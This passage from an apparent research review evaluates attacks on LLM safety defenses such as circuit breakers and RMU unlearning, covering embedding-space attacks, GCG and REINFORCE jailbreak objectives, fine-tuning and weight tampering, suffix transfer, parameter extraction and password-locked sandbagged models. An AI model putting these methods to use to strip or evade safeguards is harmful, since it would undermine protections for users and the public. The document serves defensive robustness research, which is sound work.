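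If free vectors can force a model to print anything, a successful attack doesn't always show that the model had learned what it printed. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with facts about fictional writers. They compared a Llama 2 model that had never been trained on the facts, one that had, and seven that had been trained on them and then put through different unlearning methods. When the target was the correct answer, the attack needed about three vectors on average for every model, with no statistically significant differences. An auditor using this attack would wrongly conclude that the model never trained on the facts had retained them.

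This criticism applies less to attacks whose target leaves out the answer. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 model that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, using only targets that didn't reveal the answers. Its accuracy on questions about the books rose from 3.6% to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%, and the extra knowledge must have come from the weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the attack's success, because the attacked model had 20 tries at each question and the original had one. Neither study tested RMU, the representation-level unlearning method.

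Jailbreak studies mostly use targets of this kind too, so the model itself generates most of the harmful text they obtain, though that text may be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacked models wrote at least as fluently as before, but they did not check whether the answers were correct. They measured fluency on Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, so their results do not show how good the answers are after a successful attack on a model protected by circuit breakers.

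### The re-test of circuit breakers

Attacks on image classifiers succeed essentially every time when there is no limit on how much they can change the input. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) were therefore suspicious of the low success rates that Zou and colleagues had reported for an unlimited embedding-space attack on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with the representation rerouting (RR) defense. Another reason for doubt was that the same attack reached only 92.1% and 80.4% on the two models even without RR.

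Schwinn and Geisler kept the original code and judge but switched to a more stable optimization method, started the search from a better point, and had the model produce 20 outputs per request during the search. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 outputs was harmful. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version of the attack | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B with RR |
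|---|---|---|
| Original, by Zou and colleagues | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better optimization and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 outputs judged per request | 100 | 100 |

The researchers did no further tuning, so the result did not depend on a long search for settings that worked. They also read 20 outputs that the judge had marked as harmful and 20 that it had marked as failures. The first group contained one error, but other outputs for the same request were genuine successes. The second group contained three successes that the judge had missed, so its errors did not inflate the result.

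About half of the increase comes from judging more outputs. This is fair when the attacker has a copy of the model, because they can easily generate 20 answers and keep the best one. The rates of 57.2% and 51.7% are more comparable to the original results, and even they show that the original test badly underestimated the attack.

The re-test refutes the original claim of worst-case robustness, but it doesn't show whether RR is better than no defense. Schwinn and Geisler ran the same attack on three models without circuit breakers (Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and an earlier version of Mistral-7B), and it reached a 100% success rate on each. Since every model failed, the test can't rank defenses or even distinguish a defended model from an undefended one.

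The version with one output per request might have shown whether RR had an effect. If it had succeeded on, say, 95% of requests against the same Llama-3 model without RR, the 51.7% success rate with RR would have been evidence that the defense helped. Schwinn and Geisler didn't report that comparison. They tested different undefended models and gave only the final 100% success rate for them.

We also don't know how much harder the defense makes the attack. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, the embedding-space attack also reached 100% on every model, including the much larger Llama-3-70B, but Schwinn and colleagues allowed it 2,000 optimization steps against the two circuit-breaker models and 200 against the others. Circuit breakers could therefore make the search up to ten times longer. However, the average computing times they report were between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds both with and without circuit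 breakers, which suggests that the attack didn't often need the extra steps. Either way, a few more seconds of computing would hardly hinder an attacker who has the weights.

Both sides have reservations about the attack. Zou and colleagues call it "an unrealistically strong threat model for LLMs". Schwinn and Geisler call it "an unrealistically strong threat model for proprietary robustness evaluations" and consider it relevant mostly to open models. The critics' narrower wording is more accurate, because anyone who downloads an open model can carry out the attack.

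Schwinn and Geisler also recommend the attack as a sanity check, since a low success rate for an unlimited attack suggests that something is wrong with the test.

### Weakening the attack to compare defenses

To get a usable comparison, Easley and Farquhar, who developed LIRA, weakened the attacker in two ways. They limited the share of each vector that the attacker controls, varying it from the whole vector down to 1/32. In Gemma 2 9B, whose embeddings have 3,584 numbers, the smallest share is 112 numbers per vector. They also set a minimum step size, which stops the attacker from making the finest adjustments.

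Without the minimum step, attacks succeeded almost every time against every defense. Yet the step used for Gemma 2 9B was less than a ten-thousandth of even an unusually small gap between the corresponding numbers in two tokens' embeddings. Much of the attack's power must therefore come from changes to the embeddings finer than any change of tokens could produce.

A limit on distance, the more obvious choice, would have achieved little, because when Easley and Farquhar examined successful unrestricted attacks, the vectors had almost the same length and direction as the ones the attack had started from. They justify their own two limits on the grounds that both reduce the number of bits the attacker can use.

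The table gives success rates in percent when the attacker controlled every number in the vectors but still had to respect the minimum step.

| Model | As released | Circuit breakers | LIRA | AdLIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.9 | 52.3 | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.3 | 93.7 | 75.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8 | 65.6 | 40.6 | 28.1 |

Unlike the re-test, this test showed differences between the defenses. AdLIRA, the adversarially trained version, did best on all three models. On Gemma 2 9B, it stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled whole vectors than circuit breakers did when the attacker controlled 1/32 of them. Circuit breakers made almost no difference on that model, but they cut the attack success rate by 30% on Llama 3.1 8B and 40% on Gemma 2 2B.

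Comparisons down the columns are less reliable, because the minimum step was five times larger for Gemma 2 2B than for Gemma 2 9B. AdLIRA also lowered the smallest model's score on a general-knowledge test by 5.9 percentage points, though it barely affected Gemma 2 9B's. LIRA's developers ran all of these tests themselves.

The absolute numbers mean little because no real attacker faces these restrictions, which Easley and Farquhar concede "may seem a bit strange". An attacker with the weights can ignore the minimum step, in which case AdLIRA fails too, and one without the weights can't write vectors at all. The 49.2% for Gemma 2 9B can be compared with the other numbers in its row, but it doesn't predict how often an attacker would break the model.

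The developer of a closed model can also run such tests, because it has the weights. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with the company's o1 reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. The models solved arithmetic problems, and the attacker tried to force a particular wrong answer by inserting vectors into a passage the model was told to ignore. The researchers limited the size of the vectors and varied the number of optimization steps and the amount of reasoning the model did before answering. More reasoning made the attack less likely to succeed.

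The design addresses a weakness of the circuit-breaker re-test by measuring how success changes with the attacker's effort, instead of giving a single rate at one large budget. However, the result is not direct evidence about harmful requests or representation-level defenses.

### What happens when the vectors have to become text

A customer of a closed model could run an embedding-space attack on an open model, replace each vector with the nearest token, and send the resulting text to the closed model. Schwinn and colleagues tried this conversion and found that it doesn't produce effective attacks.

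*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests why. It describes a defense that adjusts a prompt's embeddings to make the model's answer safer. The adjustments reliably changed the answer, but in every case the nearest tokens were still those of the original prompt, so converting the embeddings back to text would erase the whole effect. Attacks aim to make answers less safe, but the small displacements that Easley and Farquhar observed in successful attacks suggest that the same may be true of them.

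A better approach is to take the vocabulary into account throughout the search, as PEZ does by moving the vectors to the nearest tokens at every step. Easley and Farquhar ran both PEZ and an embedding-space attack on Gemma 2 9B. Circuit breakers barely affected the embedding-space attack, but they cut the success rate of PEZ by more than half. The embedding result alone would make them look nearly useless on this model. The released model, circuit breakers, LIRA and AdLIRA ranked in the same order under both attacks, but one comparison on one model does not establish that embedding results predict text results.

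Embedding-space attacks can also help produce text attacks. Schwinn and colleagues used one to make Llama 2 write jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, which it generally refuses to do. It wrote 200 prompts for each request, and these achieved a success rate of 43.6%. They suggest that continuous attacks could therefore eventually threaten closed models. But the embedding attack served only to make Llama 2 comply, and an attacker can more easily download an uncensored model to write the prompts. The target model still receives an ordinary text attack, much like those that PAIR generates with a second language model.

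A model that resisted all possible input vectors would also resist all possible texts. None of the defenses here comes close to that, so they can't offer that guarantee against a text-only attacker. When freely chosen vectors break a model, a text that does the same may or may not exist, and the attack doesn't show how long someone would need to find one.

The targets used in the successful attacks mostly left out the harmful content, so the models must still have been able to produce it after circuit-breaker training. A customer who can only send text therefore has to find an input that elicits it, and only attacks that produce text prompts can measure how hard that is. Schwinn and Geisler mention early reports of people getting past RR with prompts written by hand.

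## Attacks that change weights or activations, and whether API customers can come close

An attacker who has a model's weights can change its weights or activations until the defense stops working, so they don't need to find an input that gets past it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. Removing an adapter deletes the small matrices that a method such as representation rerouting (RR) adds to the original weights. Suppressing a direction leaves the weights unchanged and instead subtracts, while the model runs, the part of each activation that points in a chosen direction, such as the one associated with refusal.

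These attacks often restore what a defense suppressed, and they usually need little computation, probably because the defense is added late and changes the model so little that an attacker has little to undo. A model learns biology or programming from trillions of words of text, whereas RR trains for 20 minutes on one processor. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model.

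### Hidden or erased?

An answer from an altered model doesn't prove that the original model contained the information. If someone fine-tunes a model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, it may have learned the answers from the papers. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem with a stricter test in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They count unlearning as a failure if an attacker can recover much of the lost accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the lost knowledge.

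They applied the test to the version of Zephyr-7B released by the developers of RMU, the representation-level unlearning method. For comparison, they trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives percent accuracy on the WMDP benchmark's 1,273 biology questions. Guessing gives about 25, and the original model scored 64.4.

| What the attacker did | RMU | Refusal training |
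|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| Read the answer from an intermediate layer | 31.8 | 48.2 |
| Put an optimized text before the question | 53.9 | 49.0 |
| Deleted a small set of weights | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned on five hazardous texts | 62.4 | 57.3 |
| Removed directions from the activations | 64.7 | 50.7 |

Removing directions from the RMU model's activations restored the original model's accuracy without changing any weights, so the knowledge must have been in the weights throughout. Fine-tuning on ten examples that did not contain the tested knowledge was almost as effective, reaching 61.6% accuracy, and lowered the model's general knowledge score by less than two points.

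Łucki and colleagues had little success reading answers from the intermediate layers, as RMU's developers had found with their linear probes. But RMU adds persistent noise to the activations once the model detects a hazardous topic. If that noise stops the model from retrieving an answer, a probe will find nothing even if the weights still hold the knowledge.

The RMU model was also easier to restore by removing directions than the model with ordinary refusal training. RMU's single random target vector may explain this, since it could concentrate the method's effect in a few directions that an attacker can find and remove.

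The optimized text matters most for closed models, because an attacker needs the weights to find it but not to use it. Unlike the standard GCG attack that RMU's developers had tried, this version was designed against RMU, to keep the model from recognizing the topic, and the same text worked across many questions. Łucki and colleagues also mention that other researchers recovered moderate amounts of the knowledge with prompting techniques that don't require the weights.

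These results refute the claim that RMU removes knowledge. They provide less evidence about how well it hides that knowledge from an API customer, the kind of attacker its developers had in mind.

### Circuit breakers under the same attacks

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One was RR, which they trained to suppress hazardous biology instead of harmful answers in general. They attacked every model with five methods that change only the input and six that tamper with the weights or internal vectors, which here include the input embeddings. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, in percent.

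| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| TAR, a method designed to resist tampering | 28 | 29 | 36 |

RR lowered the model's accuracy by 44 points. The best input attack recovered 2 points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. For RMU, the best attacks recovered 8 and 31 points, respectively. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and Che and colleagues report that it can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps. Only TAR held up well, but that model could hardly write, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.8 for the original.

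The input column may overstate how well RR would resist text-only attackers behind an API. Che and colleagues required each attack to work on any question, and Łucki and colleagues describe the attacks as off the shelf. Against RMU, the best of them recovered less than a fifth of the lost accuracy. The text that Łucki and colleagues designed against RMU recovered about 70% of it, though on a different model. An attack designed against RR might also gain much more than 2 points.

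*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, from August 2026, appears to contradict the finding that tampering defeats circuit breakers. The study used password-locked models, which are trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Grafting edits activations to undo the lock. It finds a direction that separates the locked state from the unlocked one, then sets the activation's position along that direction to the value it normally has when the password is present.

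Grafting differs from suppressing a direction, which sets the position along it to zero. In one model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked. Zero is only 29% of the way, so suppression left accuracy low.

On models with a plain password lock, grafting recovered 99% of the accuracy the lock had removed. With RR added to the lock, grafting recovered −11%, meaning it made the model slightly worse. Suppressing the direction, and even fine-tuning, recovered at most 19%. More elaborate fixed edits reproduced the unlocked activations almost exactly along the relevant direction but still recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The paper's explanation is that RR acts every time the model processes text, so later layers again disrupt what an edit has repaired in an earlier one.

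But RR hadn't destroyed the capability. With the password, the model scored within 4 percentage points of the original. When the researchers removed RR's added matrices, the plain lock came back. The model still needed its password, but grafting can undo a plain lock. Any white-box attacker should therefore be able to recover the capability by removing the matrices and then grafting.

The failure of fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with Che and colleagues' results. The two studies suppressed different behavior on different models, and either difference might matter. A success is stronger evidence than a failure here, because a better attempt at fine-tuning might have worked.

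The grafting study also suggests that multiple-choice scores can overstate recovery. On a circuit-broken model released by another group, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when the researchers looked only at the model's score for the answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and actual recovery was 35%. Che and colleagues' 66% for RR is also a multiple-choice score, so it may overstate how much useful text an attacker would get from the altered model.

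For many open models, these attacks matter little in practice. Removing RR from Llama-3-8B recovers the original model, which the attacker could have downloaded instead. The attacks matter more when a developer releases a model only in its defended form, or when an outsider gets some control over the weights of a closed model.

### Removing the knowledge before training

If a late defense only hides a capability, a developer could try to stop the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They compared the filtered models with one trained on the unfiltered data and then given circuit breakers, alone or combined with latent adversarial training.

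Neither circuit breakers nor filtering was clearly better against attacks on the input. Circuit breakers held up better against an attack that needed only text, which filled the prompt with 16 examples of similar questions and answers. Filtering did better on average against a variant of GCG. Results were also mixed for attacks on the activations, and depended on whether the model saw a list of possible answers.

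The filtered models held up better against fine-tuning than circuit breakers did. They resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training defenses had withstood. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a customer could disable them by accident. Training on the same articles left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged.

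The better defense depends on the attacker. For a model that anyone can download, filtering is clearly more durable. For a model behind a text-only API, the experiment gives much less reason to prefer filtering, and circuit breakers do better when the prompt contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and put a passage containing the answer into each prompt. The filtered models could read the answer in the passage. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, because they interfere with the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. API customers can also paste passages into their prompts, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help.

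The two defenses worked best together. Yet no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.

All of this evidence comes from small models without instruction training, tested on biology questions. Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at preventing behavior. A model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique, but it doesn't need them to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. Circuit breakers target both knowledge and behavior, so filtering could replace only part of what they do.

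### Hosted fine-tuning

API customers can't edit a model's weights themselves, but some providers will fine-tune a model for them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy and serves it through the API. The customer never sees weights, activations or gradients, so they can't remove an adapter or suppress a direction. But they can fine-tune, which is among the most effective attacks on open models.

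Fine-tuning through an API can undo ordinary safety training. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) describes an early experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised its safeguards. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning removed the safeguards of the strongest tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, despite the companies' moderation systems.

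Experiments on open models suggest that fine-tuning through an API would also defeat a representation-level defense if the provider applied the defense before training the model on the customer's examples. Screening those examples for harmful content would not be enough, since training on Wikipedia articles disabled circuit breakers, and training on ten examples that did not contain the tested knowledge largely undid RMU. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) notes that a tuned model can also look harmless in tests and misbehave only under conditions that the attacker knows.

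A provider still has options that the developer of an open model lacks. It can apply RR after the customer's training, and for a small model this takes little enough compute to do for every customer. It can also run an activation probe. The customer's training doesn't change the probe's own weights, but it may change the model's activations enough to make the probe less accurate. Finally, the provider can test whether the suppressed behavior has come back. Success on an untuned model is poor evidence that these measures, though they seem sensible, would work on one that a customer has deliberately trained to misbehave.

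Providers screen fine-tuning. According to Microsoft's 2025 Azure documentation, a training job fails if the data contains too much harmful content, and Azure tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 categories of harmful behavior that the company tests for after training, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too often in any of them.

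OpenAI is also phasing out access to fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to the service on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, organizations have been able to start new training jobs only if they had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will lose that ability on January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. For supervised fine-tuning, the guide lists only three versions of GPT-4.1, an older family than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI now recommends as a replacement for many retired models. OpenAI plans to shut down the smallest of the three on October 23, 2026.

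Other companies still offer fine-tuning, mostly for small models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model, and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku in June 2026. Google has offered no tunable model through its Gemini API since May 2025. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* explained this in August 2025 and directed customers to Vertex AI, where Google Cloud listed Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite as tunable in December 2025.

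API customers generally can't change a model's weights, and hosted fine-tuning is the main exception. It mostly affects models smaller or older than a provider's best, and it doesn't help a customer who can only send prompts to the provider's standard model.

### Extracting parameters through an API

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens with each answer, and some let the customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that an attacker can combine these features to reconstruct the model's scores for its whole vocabulary, which no production API known to the researchers provided directly. With enough of these scores, the attacker can work out some of the model's parameters.

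This is possible because a model computes the scores by multiplying its last activation by a final matrix. In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, the 4,096 numbers in the activation determine all of the about 128,000 scores, so the lists of scores vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An attacker who collects enough lists can discover that number, which is the width of the model, and can recover the final matrix up to a change of coordinates.

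In Llama-3-8B, that matrix would have about 524 million entries, or 6.5% of the model's parameters. Knowing it would not be enough to defeat a representation-level defense, because RR and RMU act on earlier layers, and the attacker learns nothing about the weights there. The attacker also can't compute gradients through the whole model or change any part of the provider's copy.

The reconstructed scores may be more useful to a jailbreaker than the matrix, because they can guide an automated search for prompts. That could make attacks on a defended model more efficient, though each attempt would take extra queries. This version of the attack needs both the probabilities and the ability to adjust the scores, so a provider can stop it by withholding either one.

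### Weight theft

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything that someone with a downloaded model can do. Che and colleagues say that tampering attacks directly measure the risk from leaked models, open models and models with fine-tuning APIs.

The thief could fine-tune away RR or RMU, and the results on open models suggest this would take little time. If the developer had stored RR's matrices separately, the thief could leave them out. An activation probe would offer no protection, because the thief would not have to run it. The provider's filters, usage logs and account suspensions would no longer apply either.

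Filtered training data would still help, since the thief would have to find the missing knowledge elsewhere. But even the filtered models failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a passage containing the answer. A developer who keeps a model closed relies on server security to prevent these attacks, and a defense inside the model can't make up for a breach.

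## Do white-box results predict text-only results?

A white-box result could be informative about text-only attackers in three ways. The attack may produce text that also works when a customer types it into the same model. That text may also work on a different model, such as a closed one. Finally, the success rate may help predict how a model will do against text attacks that nobody has tried yet, if models that do badly under white-box attack also do badly under those.

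A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. For instance, the unrestricted embedding-space attack produces no text that anyone could type, and because it breaks every model, it can't show which models will resist text-only attacks better.

### Text found with gradients, on the same model

If a search finds a string that gets a harmful answer, the string should also work for anyone who types it into the same model, as long as the software splits it into the same tokens and adds the same hidden instructions. Random sampling may change the result of a single try. The provider may also filter inputs, and many strings found with gradients are gibberish, which is easier to spot than ordinary prose. Zou and colleagues think filters for improbable text work only against attackers who don't adapt to them.

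The hard part for an API customer is finding the string. GCG searches for one that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, runs the model on the resulting strings, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there.

In Zou and colleagues' own tests, GCG succeeded on only 2.5% of requests against Llama-3-8B with representation rerouting (RR), even though the search used gradients from the defended model, which is far more access than any API customer has. But the search may have had the wrong objective, so the low rate is not necessarily good news for a provider.

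Confirm Labs, a research group, raised this possibility in the post *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, soon after the code for circuit breakers came out. The group noted that the original attacks all tried to force a particular kind of opening. When it aimed for a different opening, it found the defended model "moderately vulnerable". It based this finding on a single request, so the result isn't a success rate.

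The group's other attack, described in *FLRT* (2024), did more damage. Roughly speaking, it uses internal activations to search for a prompt that makes the target model's internal states resemble those of a copy already altered to be toxic. The result is still only a prompt. According to the post, this attack easily broke the circuit-breaker model, even when the prompt also had to be fluent text, which a gibberish filter would not catch.

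Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give a clearer diagnosis. In one of their examples, GCG found a string that made the model Gemma 1.1 7B start with the desired opening more than 60% of the time, and the model then finished the answer harmlessly. A search that aims only at the opening can succeed by its own standard and still fail as an attack. Their objective targets the whole answer instead:

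maximize over x: P(harmful | x) = Σ P(y | x) × harmfulness(y)

Here x is the prompt, the sum runs over all possible answers y, and harmfulness is the probability an automated judge assigns to an answer being harmful. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the attack samples a few, scores them, and searches for prompts that make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Ordinary GCG is the special case that considers only one answer, the fixed opening, and counts it as fully harmful.

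Geisler and colleagues ran GCG with both objectives on 200 HarmBench requests, without changing its other settings. Each search ran on the model it was attacking. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Tested by | Model | Without RR | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Zou and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| GCG | Zou and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 44.5 | 2.5 |
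| GCG | Geisler and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 35 | 2 |
| GCG with the new objective | Geisler and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 73 | 23 |

The original test therefore overstated how hard it is to find a text that beats RR. The defense still cut the stronger attack's success by 68%, compared with 94% for ordinary GCG.

The abstract of the REINFORCE paper gives a higher figure, 50%, for the circuit-breaker model. That figure covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the search started from the undefended model's harmful answers. This is a fair test of an attacker who has an undefended copy, but the result isn't comparable with the 2%, which covers all 200 requests.

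The 23% figure probably overstates how often this attack got a usable answer. The attack optimizes the verdict of the same classifier that later counts the successes, so it may have exploited that classifier's mistakes. The classifier also counts the defended model's stuttering answers as full successes. But the figure probably understates how often a determined attacker could get a usable answer, because Geisler and colleagues had limited computing power and counted only one answer per request.

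In a side experiment on undefended Llama 3, they replaced the gradient with random token swaps but still used the new objective to choose among the results. This beat standard GCG by a large margin, so the objective seems to matter more here than access to gradients. An attacker without gradients would still need to know how likely the model is to give particular answers. A text-only API doesn't provide this, but an API that returned enough output scores might.

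### From one model to another

An API customer usually has to find the attack text on another model and hope that it transfers. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG made this a well-known concern by reporting that strings found on small open models also worked on large proprietary ones. Later measurements have shown less transfer. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) cite a re-measurement in which GCG strings succeeded on 12% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0% against GPT-4, according to a judge they consider too lenient.

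Their own method does better by producing many strings. They trained a language model to write gibberish strings for any request, using example strings that had each broken four open models at once. The table shows the percentage of 50 requests that succeeded when the attacker could try 200 strings on each.

| Target | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 12 |
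| GPT-4o mini | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 18 |

A small addition to the strings raised the figure for GPT-4 to 22%. The average string, which was gibberish written without any access to the targets, had a much lower success rate than those in the table, because one success in 200 tries was enough for an attack to count as successful. A provider can also easily notice an attacker who sends 200 strange messages per request.

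*TAO-Attack* tests the version that takes less effort, in which one string has to work for every request. A string found on Vicuna-7B, an old open model, succeeded on 82% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also did better than earlier methods against GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, but its success rates there were low. The targets were already old when the paper appeared in March 2026, so these numbers are a poor guide to the models that companies sell now. They also don't show why a closed model resisted, because an outsider can't easily tell whether the model's training or a filter in front of it stopped the attack.

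Attacks can also transfer between sets of safeguards. The 2025 STACK study found that attacks developed on a stand-in system, made up of a model and its filters, sometimes worked on a target system the attacker could not access.

For representation-level defenses, the most relevant attacker has an undefended copy of the protected model, which could happen if a provider took an open model, added RR and served it through an API. Kumar and colleagues ran almost this experiment. They used the published scripts to train circuit breakers into Llama-2-7B-Chat, then attacked it with strings from a generator trained on the undefended version. With 200 tries per request, the generator broke the undefended model on 95 of 100 test requests and the defended model on none.

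They then tried all 520 requests in AdvBench, the dataset that had also supplied the generator's training requests, and got harmful answers to 10. They counted 65 successful strings across those 10 requests, out of about 104,000 tries in total, or roughly one in 1,600. Of the 65 strings, 22 were already in the generator's training data. An attacker relying on the undefended copy could therefore get past the defense, but rarely did.

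One plausible reason RR would weaken this kind of transfer is that a search on an undefended copy only has to find a string that gets past the refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the causes of transfer in models' activations, and cites earlier findings that jailbreaks often make the activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one. On a model with RR, getting past the refusal isn't enough, because the model enters the states that RR disrupts once it starts on a harmful answer, and the search didn't select for strings that avoid this.

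The other reason, which gives RR less credit, is that these strings depend on fine details of the weights, so almost any change to the weights might spoil them. *Snare* (2026) compared open models with versions altered by LoRA, a technique that adds small trainable matrices and that RR also uses. Strings found on either version of a model almost never worked on the other. However, the altered versions carried the paper's own defense, which is designed to mislead searches of this kind, so LoRA training for another purpose might not have the same effect.

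Reading the defended model's answers to the failed attacks would help to separate the two explanations. Gibberish would suggest that the string got past the refusal and RR then disrupted the answer, while a normal refusal would suggest that the string had stopped working.

The difference matters because an attacker can get around either obstacle by searching on a better copy of the model. The code for RR is public and training is quick, so anyone with the undefended model can make a defended version and attack that. This copy would not match the provider's model exactly, so the strings might fail again if they are very sensitive to the weights. If they fail on the provider's model mainly because the search didn't account for RR, a search that does could work much better. Kumar and colleagues did not test transfer between two separately trained circuit-breaker models, although that result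 would be more useful to a provider than the 0 out of 100.

### Predicting text attacks from white-box scores

A provider that doesn't care about any particular string might still want to use a white-box test as a stress test, much as engineers load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. Che and colleagues make this comparison to structural engineering, and part of their unlearning study examines whether it holds for language models.

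The researchers needed many models to compare, so they saved eight snapshots during training for each of their eight unlearning methods. One model released by another group brought the total to 65. For each model, they measured how much accuracy on the biology questions each attack recovered. The five text attacks stood in for attacks not yet invented, since no defense had been trained against them. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an attack known only to the researchers affiliated with the institute.

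The results of some tampering attacks correlated with those of text attacks. Models that recovered more biology knowledge when their input embeddings or activations were perturbed, when some of their weights were deleted, or when they were fine-tuned on harmless text also tended to recover more under text attacks. The embedding-space attack was mild because its perturbation was limited in size and had to work for every question.

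The better of two versions of fine-tuning on biology texts recovered at least as much as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the institute's secret attack on 60. Che and colleagues therefore suggest treating the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown text attack could achieve.

Results from different text attacks also correlated with one another, at between 0.78 and 0.97. Adding tampering results to text results raised the correlation between the predicted and actual performance of the best text attack on a model from 0.77 to 0.83, but it did not consistently improve predictions for the average text attack. For a rough idea of how a model will handle ordinary text attacks, running a few other text attacks seems to work about as well as tampering.

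Part of the correlation may come from how the study measures success. An attack can't recover knowledge the model never lost, so every attack will recover little from an early snapshot, where unlearning has barely begun. This alone makes the attacks look related. Che and colleagues gave such models less weight, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. They also warn that the 65 models are not independent, and they use their significance tests only for intuition.

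The relationship was weaker on a separate biology test from the UK institute, where most tampering results were poor predictors of which models would do badly. The main exceptions were pruning (deleting weights) and harmless fine-tuning. The relationship was weaker still for jailbreaks, which most providers would ask about. Across nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RR and latent adversarial training, there was no clear correlation between tampering results and the results of the five standard text attacks. Tampering results did correlate well with those of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. But with only nine models, a single unusual one can have a large influence on the correlation, and one of the nine was an uncensored model.

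Fine-tuning also doesn't set a firm upper limit on text attacks. In the password-locked models with RR, the password, a short piece of text, restored nearly all of the accuracy that fine-tuning mostly failed to recover, though an attacker would have to know the password. For other models, the limit is too loose to be very useful. In Che and colleagues' own tests against RR, the best tampering attack recovered 20 times as much accuracy as the best text attack.

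### Training on vectors, testing on text

A training experiment can provide better evidence than a correlation. If resistance to white-box attacks carries over to text, training a model against perturbed input vectors should also make it harder to break with text prompts. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on several small open models.

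Xhonneux and colleagues' method works like latent adversarial training, except that it slightly perturbs the input vectors instead of later activations. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The other, CAPO, instead limits how far the model drifts from the original. Both need little computation because they don't search for attack text. The researchers used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2, the earlier defense that trains against GCG. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the same advantage to continuous adversarial training in general.

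The table gives success rates in percent, before and after training, for text attacks that the training never used.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
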